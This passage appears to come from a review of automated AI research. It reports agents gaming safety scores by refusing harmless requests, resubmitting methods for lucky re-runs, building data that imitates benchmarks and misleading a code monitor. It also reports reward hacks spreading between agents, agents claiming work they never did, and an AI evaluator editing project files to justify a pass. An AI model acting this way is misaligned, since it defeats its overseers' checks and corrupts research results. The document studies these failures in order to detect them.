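All ten selected methods passed the gate, but all ten also lowered the model's score on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically clear, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance, even though several failures shared the same original model. Chen and colleagues accept that the gate rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. General knowledge scores held up better, staying flat or rising for eight of the ten methods.

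The same thing happened in two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The agents tried to fix ten failures at once, and their submissions were scored with Petri. The researchers expected the agents to make the models look safe by having them refuse harmless requests, so they added a gate to reject submissions that did this. On the smaller model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had failed that gate. The highest-scoring rejected submission scored 48.0, while the best accepted one scored 21.6 and was exactly at the limit for refusals. On the larger model, the winning submission cleared the limit by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10.

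These refusal rates were still very low, so the accepted models were probably not much less helpful. But every submission that scored between the winner and the 48.0 on the smaller model failed the gate. Worryingly, if nobody had thought of the gate, the pipeline would have chosen a model that refused more, because its safety score was much better.

Petri was no longer an independent test in these searches, because the agents were optimizing for it. The same limitation applies to the study's most ambitious result, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts scored on a test the agent could see,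 so it is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

### Lucky re-runs and shared code

After each search, AI monitors reviewed the agents' logs, including their written reasoning. Of 1,601 attempts, they confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent had built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported.

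Deliberate cheating does not explain much in this study. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

The rule against re-runs also covers only the most obvious way to benefit from noise. An agent can make a trivial change to a method and submit it again, which gives it almost the same second chance without breaking any rule. This may have been common, since 98% of the methods on sycophancy used one basic technique from the literature. Many of the variations were presumably sincere attempts to improve that technique, and some worked. Others may have amounted to re-runs, and neither the agents nor the monitors would necessarily have known which ones did.

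The agents could also read one another's code on the forum, which might let cheating spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. These agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model.

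Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected or showed that an audit had reversed the decision, but rejection did not stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

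Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as a kind of permission. A cheat also gives other agents working code they might not have figured out alone, which would help explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after the first cheat in the networks, 30% of agents were cheating without warnings, compared with 12% with them.

It's hard to know how far this applies to the alignment researchers. Their leaderboard resembled Vaid's record, since it showed each agent which of its teammates' methods had scored well, with the code attached. But Vaid's agents could pass only by cheating, while the alignment researchers could raise their scores honestly, and monitors checked each method before the evaluator scored it. The alignment researchers also began each attempt in a fresh session. In Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted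 cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, but this difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. The 2.4% rate doesn't suggest that cheating spread among the alignment researchers.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. It often copied exploits from a teammate's code, in more than half of its submissions for one kind of exploit and fewer than a fifth for another, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Neither study tested Opus 4.6 or 4.8, the models used for most of the automated alignment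 researchers.

Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would keep many cheats from gaining the approval that helps them spread. But on a leaderboard like the one Chen and colleagues used, it would gradually turn the hidden benchmark into another visible check, because the forum would show which of 150 attempts had passed it.

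## How much can an interpretability result pass without explaining the model?

An explanation of a model's internals is harder to check than the models the alignment agents trained, so interpretability researchers rely on indirect scores. Several groups have tested these scores on material that should fail, such as features with random directions and untrained networks. Much of this material passed or came close, even though no research pipeline was selecting for high scores.

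### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding together about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained SAEs of four standard designs on these activations, giving each SAE 3,200 features to learn and a target of 20 active at once.

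The usual score for an SAE is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures. A true feature counted as found if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs scored about 0.67 but found almost none of them. One of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs scored about 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

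Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues instead built SAEs that were partly unable to learn. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how strongly each feature activates, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. They made three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the feature directions stay random, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
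- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and feature directions train.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on three more scores. For interpretability, one language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

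On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the best baseline for each score nearly matched the fully trained SAE: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, these figures come from different baselines, and no single one did well on everything:

| SAE (BatchTopK design) | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
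|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. So the scores contain some information about whether an SAE has learned its features, but the gaps are often small.

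The baselines are also less random than they sound. The interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, and the encoder determines that. The Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline, which scored 0.87, has a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions can also change quite a lot during training. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is high for Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and the sparse probing score from 0.66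 to 0.64. An SAE can apparently score well with much less learning than researchers had assumed, though it probably needs some.

Another weakness of the causal editing score is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. One frozen SAE for Meta's Llama-3-8B had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance on sparse probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527.

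### Features of networks that learned nothing

A frozen SAE still receives activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Adebayo and colleagues had done much the same with saliency maps.

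A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. On smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the score fell almost to chance. The score can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but an untrained model can also have structure.

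One possible reason is that a random network still receives ordinary text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" enters the network as the same vector each time, and the random layers may largely preserve this pattern. An SAE can then find a feature that activates on that word, and "the word 'serendipitous'" would describe it accurately. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned a concept. Heap and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and leave the cause open.

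Heap and colleagues did separate the two kinds of network with a different measure, which calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, most features continued to respond to one or a few words. This measure takes little compute, but a feature can respond to many words without representing anything coherent, and the noise control had a consistently high spread.

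Even a method that responds correctly to random weights can mislead. GradCAM passed the weight-randomization test, but *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that altering a model can make GradCAM's maps misleading while reducing accuracy by only about 2%. Changes aimed at one explanation method often made others misleading too, so agreement between methods would not necessarily have exposed the problem. Unlike the other cases here, this one involved deliberate tampering.

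### When the alignment map does the work

Researchers often treat interventions as stronger evidence than descriptions, because an intervention tests whether changing something inside the model changes its answer. In causal abstraction, a more precise version of this idea, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable and tests whether the model behaves as if it contained that variable.

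In the earlier names task, a model should answer that John gave the drink to Mary. A possible algorithm first records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. To test this, the researcher patches only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the record. If the algorithm is right, the answer should change as it predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these patches that produce the predicted answer.

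The record of a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train an alignment map to find it. The map is a reversible function that converts the activation into new coordinates, where the variable has its own slot. The researchers swap the contents of that slot and convert the result back into an activation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test tells researchers almost nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives a perfect score, provided that:

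- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can act like a lookup table. It can recover the inputs from the activations and produce new activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, even if the network computes its own answers in a completely different way.

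In experiments, the maps worked even on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on the names task with Pythia models that had random weights. For one model, a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps, which can only combine activations by weighted sums, followed the model's ability much more closely.

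The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it. For one algorithm on a simpler task, none of the maps scored much above 50%. The flexible maps also did badly on the names task when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem.

### A perfect score in a three-neuron network

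Simpler maps can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output *y*. It has three neurons between input and output:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The signal travels through *h*₃. The first neuron also holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

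Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its input along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value of *v* from a run on 5:

1. The two runs have activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by 4/√2 along *v*.
2. Moving the first activation by this amount along *v* adds (2, 2, 0) to it, which gives (3, 2, 1).
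3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

This is what the network outputs for an input of 5, and the same thing happens with any pair of numbers. The direction *v* therefore scores 100%. Because *h*₃ also scores 100%, the researcher can't tell from the scores which one the network normally uses. The patch along *v* works because the difference in *h*₁ pushes *h*₂ away from 0, which never happens in an ordinary run.

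Makelov and colleagues found a weaker version of this in GPT-2 Small on the names task. They trained a direction in one layer that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although replacing the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also trained a direction in the residual stream, the main channel between layers. This direction reversed the model's preference, even after they removed the corresponding part.

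Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even when the answer stays the same, because several parts of the model contribute to the answer. In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that the resulting direction matched a dummy algorithm that returns the other sentence's answer, and that even a perfect match with that algorithm would explain nothing.

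They also argued that the removal test would wrongly reject *h*₃ in the three-neuron network, because they calculated that patching 5 into 1 along what remains of *h*₃ gives only 1.8. That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The output is also 5 for the misleading direction *v*, so the test still doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a simple case, because rotating the coordinates can make the two directions swap roles.

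The two sides probably disagreed less than their argument over the word suggests. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which kept the same title.

### A grammar rule that the model does not use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of the problem. An English language model might correctly choose "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. However, an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs. Patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man would then change "is" to "are", as if the model used a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs.

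The combined direction is a parasite feature. It consists of a direction that distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always combine two such directions if the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first. They also found such a map for the absurd rule in Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. The map was only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use, and it worked on sentences that were not used to train it.

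No researcher would propose this rule, so it would be unlikely to mislead anyone. A second example is more worrying because the rule is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and an interpretability benchmark lists this as something a language model might do. Sutter and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to hold the carried one, since patching it changed the answer by ten as predicted. But removing the two-dimensional space that contained it lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

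Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small fall in accuracy is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use this direction. Sutter and colleagues have no exact definition of when two directions are unrelated. They regard the earlier examples of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. However, they partly agree with the reply, because a direction can overlap with inactive parts of a model and still be genuine.

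### What this means for a pipeline, and for the list of checks

None of these studies rewarded a research pipeline for its scores, so applying their findings to pipelines is an inference. The difference between a good result and an empty one is often small enough that picking the best of many runs could hide it. For example, the Frozen Decoder SAE in the table averaged 0.692 on sparse probing over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.014. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 150 such runs would average about 0.73, slightly above the 0.72 average of the fully trained SAE. This estimate is rough because three runs are too few to measure the spread well.

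A pipeline could accidentally produce something similar to a frozen SAE. In one ordinary SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most feature directions had barely moved. An agent trying to save computing time might reasonably stop there. If the other scores held up as well as they did for the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the agent would have no sign that the features were still close to random.

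Causal tests carry a different risk, because the alignment map is already found by searching for a high score. A pipeline could also search over algorithms, layers and types of map, and it would tend to keep the more flexible maps because they fit more algorithms. It might also test many more hypotheses than a person would, and parasite features become misleading when the hypothesis sounds plausible.

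One could reasonably reply that each gap became a new check once someone found it. Korznikov and colleagues turned their baselines into a short protocol for anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical test that could apply to any explanation. A researcher runs the same method on many randomized networks and counts how often it scores at least as well as on the real one. If it never does so on 99 randomized networks, the *p*-value is 1/100. The paper argues that no artifact of random computation can pass this test if the researcher randomizes all the weights.

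A pipeline that has to pass this longer list of checks will probably produce fewer false results. Older checks can also catch newly discovered kinds of false results. For example, the false carry in Llama would have failed the Mechanist pipeline's first condition, because removing it lowered accuracy by about 0.003 instead of the required 0.30.

But a longer list doesn't remove the effect of repeated attempts, and the randomized-network test checks for only one kind of error. The false carry would probably pass that test because it depends on a real ability to add, which a random network lacks.

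A pipeline like Mechanist, which draws on earlier studies, could adopt a new baseline soon after publication. That would be good practice, but its results would then be selected to pass that baseline too. The pipeline would still miss gaps that nobody has noticed. The July 2025 proof about unrestricted maps left linear maps as the natural safeguard. The paper on parasite features, which appeared 16 months later, showed that linear maps can fail too.

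## What do reviewers find when they look beyond the standard list?

Most of the faults reviewers have found in AI-generated research are cruder than a parasite feature. Agents describe experiments they never ran, or draw conclusions that their own numbers contradict. Running an ordinary sanity check and reading the result would have exposed many of these faults.

Why a result is wrong affects what the evidence can show. A careless error, such as a misread number, would occur even if nobody kept the best of many attempts. A tuned result was kept because it scored well on a check. Running the standard checks properly will catch many careless errors, but a tuned result has already passed them. The direction of a fault gives a rough clue to its cause. Careless errors should sometimes make a result look worse than it is, while tuning should make it look better. But agents also tend to be optimistic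 about their own work, so their careless errors may make results look better too.

### Running the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI evaluator called MechEvalAgent and applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating published studies and half by working on open questions, such as which components of a model handle sarcasm. Humans had written the other ten. The evaluator reads the plan, code and data as well as the report, and reruns the experiments. It then completes a yes-or-no checklist on three subjects:

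- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh agent that can't see the report gets the same results.
- **Generalizability:** whether the findings carry over to a new model, new data or a related task.

Three of the paper's authors completed the same checklists, with one reviewer per project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the humans missed. The extra problems were mostly in reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the longest to check. The human reviews took 2.2 hours on average, so more time or a second reviewer might have narrowed the gap.

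More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These figures overstate the problems because they include missing packages and crashes that an agent fixed in its next step. Among the human projects, one included a notebook file that would not open, and another lacked the code for robustness tests that its paper reported.

The unsupported conclusions are more worrying. One agent repeated the research on the names task and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name its circuit retained. A good circuit should retain most of that preference, but this one retained −4.2%, so it slightly favored the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for unanswerable questions, although removing this circuit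 had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The human reviewer of that project noted only that the justification was insufficient.

Neither result looks tuned, because both agents had the bad number and reported success anyway. The Mechanist pipeline's gate, which requires a set of heads to matter more than random sets, would have rejected the second circuit. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes base conclusions like the first on memories of published work.

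In a third project, the agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this. It reported 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the whole dataset. This was probably carelessness, since an agent trying to look good would hardly have chosen a subset that lowered its score. In a fourth project, a human reviewer noticed that the effect an agent reported for one neuron, +0.13, came from a translation task alone and not from the average over all the tasks. The agent could have made a mistake or picked the number that looked best.

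*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk about an early version of the evaluator, describes an agent whose "validation" code never ran the model and only checked whether a component appeared in the agent's own list of components. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) attributes such failures to a lack of procedural knowledge. The agents know words such as "ablation" and "patching" but not how to carry them out. This supports carelessness as the explanation. However, an empty validation step would satisfy any reviewer who only checks that the report mentions validation, so optimizing a pipeline for that reviewer's scores would create no pressure to replace the step.

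The full evaluator, which could read and run the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time on average. These restricted versions tended to fail too many projects, so their lower agreement was not simply due to accepting flawed work.

Bai and colleagues remark in a footnote that MechEvalAgent can find more problems without its checklist, because it is free to explore other aspects of the research. They describe this as anecdotal and give no numbers, and some of the extra problems could be false alarms. The remark is therefore only weak evidence that a fixed list limits what a reviewer notices.

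In early runs, the evaluator also sometimes violated its instructions by editing a project's source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files. Tan acknowledges that his group does not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

### An answer the model already knew

Researchers can test an agent by giving it a problem that humans have already solved and comparing the answers. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues had looked competitive with experts on this comparison. But when they prompted its underlying model to describe the circuit for the names task, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the exact attention heads and what each one does.

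A reviewer could easily have missed this. The model did not mention recognizing the task during its analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology. It also failed to reproduce the published answer perfectly, even though it could effectively recall it. On another task, tracking which object is in which box, the model showed no sign of recalling the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one. GPT-5, the AI judge that compared the agent's answers with the experts', could also recall the names circuit.

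To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results it received. They made a randomly shuffled version of each result and gave the agent a mixture:

(1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once *α* exceeded 0.7, so the agent did depend on its evidence. If it were only reciting what it remembered, its accuracy should have stayed about the same even at *α* = 1, where the results were pure noise. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed. Memory might have filled the gaps, but the agent might also have seen the real pattern through the noise, since the real result still made up 30% of the mixture even at *α* = 0.7. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much memory helped.

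The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks. A pipeline rewarded for matching published answers would tend to keep explanations that repeat their mistakes.

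Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap two parts of each head separately: the part that determines which positions the head reads from (KQ), and the part that determines what information it passes on (OV). The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is then

*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (*d*ₖ + *d*ₒ)

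where *d*ₖ and *d*ₒ measure how much the model's predictions for the next token change after the KQ and OV swaps. An agent that has grouped the heads by function should have put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For the names task in GPT-2 Small, random groups scored −0.28 on average, the experts' groups 0.21 and the agent's 0.03. In four of the five tasks tested, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts'.

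This score has no answer key that a model could have memorized, but it covers only part of the explanation. An agent could group the heads correctly, describe their function wrongly and still get full credit. Haklay and colleagues also suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which would make it a visible check. On a task about completing acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the experts'. We can't tell from the score alone whether that grouping was really better or came from a lucky run.

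Reviewers therefore can't treat a published answer as a withheld test, even if the agent has no internet access. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using two papers that were not yet public. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each paper, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

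The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question, and two papers are too few to generalize from. The agents' response to criticism is still informative. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and their own automated review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and continued with the same unpromising research. Caveats help readers but don't fix a poor experiment, so a pipeline that passed drafts with enough caveats would be selecting for careful wording.

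### Setting traps for four faults

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an audit that checked two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misused metrics and selection after the fact. The systems' task was to classify sequences of colored shapes. The auditors designed a separate test for each fault, which makes it easier to tell carelessness from selection than in a review of finished papers.

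| Fault | The trap | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | A choice of 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, with or without the best known scores | Agent Laboratory chose from the first four listed in 82% of cases. Seeing the best known scores raised The AI Scientist v2's share of choices from the easiest level from 18% to 47%. |
| Learning from test data | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honest score should not be far above 80% or 70% | The auditors found no leakage as they had defined it, but four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs scored above 97%. |
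| Reporting the more flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, with label errors that lowered one more than the other | Agent Laboratory's choice depended heavily on which metric the prompt listed first. |
| Keeping whatever did best on the test | Five finished projects whose test scores the auditors reversed, leaving the training and validation scores alone | The AI Scientist v2's choice of the project with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49%. For Agent Laboratory it rose from 1% to 10%. |

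Agent Laboratory's choice of metrics looks careless. In all 20 runs where the prompt listed one metric first, it reported only that metric, including the ten where the other metric would have made the results look better. Its preference for the first few datasets on the list was equally arbitrary.

The last trap revealed selection based on test scores. In both systems, the component that chooses which project to develop or report could see these scores, and it relied on them even when the training and validation scores favored a different choice. The AI Scientist v2's shift toward easier datasets also favored results that would look good, but it happened while the system was proposing ideas, before it had any results to select.

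The suspiciously high scores in the second trap don't all have the same explanation. The AI Scientist v2 often used a small part of the data it had received or created new data, and sometimes didn't disclose this in the paper. The auditors attribute this to internal feedback that favors quick ways of getting high scores. A reader who saw only a score of 100% couldn't tell that it came from different data.

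The auditors also tested whether an AI model could detect the faults. Liu and colleagues report that its accuracy was 53.7% with only the finished paper and 81.5% with the logs and code. An earlier version of the audit gave lower figures, 51% and 74%. Half the projects in that version contained the fault, so the model did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Access to the logs and code raised its detection of selection after the fact from 32% to 67% of cases, probably because a paper needn't mention the attempts that the system discarded.

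Even with this extra information, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The auditors had planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs. This meant they knew what those faults were, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### A standard the agents could read

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) told agents in advance what their work had to achieve. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful follow-up would need. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to review and improve their work.

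Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity item, one of which required the numbers in the paper to match the logs. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. None of the 135 met all the conditions the scientists had set for success.

The most common integrity failures seem to come mostly from carelessness, although many would have made the result look better. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. In 23 submissions an agent had used held-out data during development, which is closer to tuning than to carelessness.

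No submission succeeded, partly because one failed item was enough to disqualify a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the items specific to each problem. If meeting 90% of the scientists' success conditions had been enough, four of its 15 submissions would have met that part of the standard. More submissions failed for inadequate files or records (128 of 135) than for missing the scientific targets (83). GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead over the other agents may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

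These agents knew the standard, so every item was a visible check under the definitions used here, yet most agents failed to meet the standard. They received no scores while they worked, so they had to judge their own progress, and they judged it leniently. Lee and colleagues examined 64 submissions in detail and found 58 in which an agent had accepted a limited check as proof of success or overlooked contradictory evidence.

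In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program from the faulty schedule to check whether its experiments were complete. The program counted 41 of 41 experiments as complete, although the four at the other setting had never run. A result tuned to pass a check can also go undetected when the check contains the same mistake as the work, but this error went undetected without anyone selecting for results that passed.

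The automated alignment researchers, by contrast, received a score after each attempt and raised their scores considerably. The two settings differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that selection pressure comes mainly from the scores and much less from knowing the list. Extra time without scores didn't seem to help. The same agent's longer runs passed no more items than its shorter ones, although this compares runs on different problems rather than repeated attempts at one.

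Newer models made fewer integrity errors. No submission from Claude Opus 5 passed every integrity item, while four from Opus 5.5 did, and GPT-6 Astra passed almost twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, tuned results will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they don't become more common. A check for mismatches between the paper and the code would then catch a smaller share of all false results.

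### When the reviewer is also an AI

An AI reviewer is cheap enough to run on every draft, so a pipeline can use its verdict as a score. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment, BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Liu and colleagues also cite a study that found that rewording a paper without changing its content could change its score.

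BadScientist was a deliberate attack, so its acceptance rate doesn't show how often an ordinary pipeline would fool a reviewer. But a pipeline could find the same weaknesses without being designed to. If it rewrites a paper several times and keeps the version that scores best, it will keep any wording the reviewer favors, whether or not the research has improved.

Human peer review is not a very reliable alternative. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a major AI conference reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

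Liu and colleagues use game theory to examine what might happen when researchers and reviewers adapt to each other. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, while the rest do more exploratory research. Let *y* be the share of reviews that rely on superficial signals of quality. In their main example, the advantage of each shortcut over the careful option is:

author's advantage = −0.1 + 0.4*y*

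reviewer's advantage = −0.2 + 0.4*x*

Authors gain from writing for acceptance when more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers gain from superficial reviewing when more than half of authors write for acceptance, because the extra workload makes careful reviews take more effort. If both shares are above these thresholds, each group's shortcuts encourage the other's, and eventually nearly everyone takes them. If both are below, careful work eventually becomes the norm. When only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on how quickly each group adapts.

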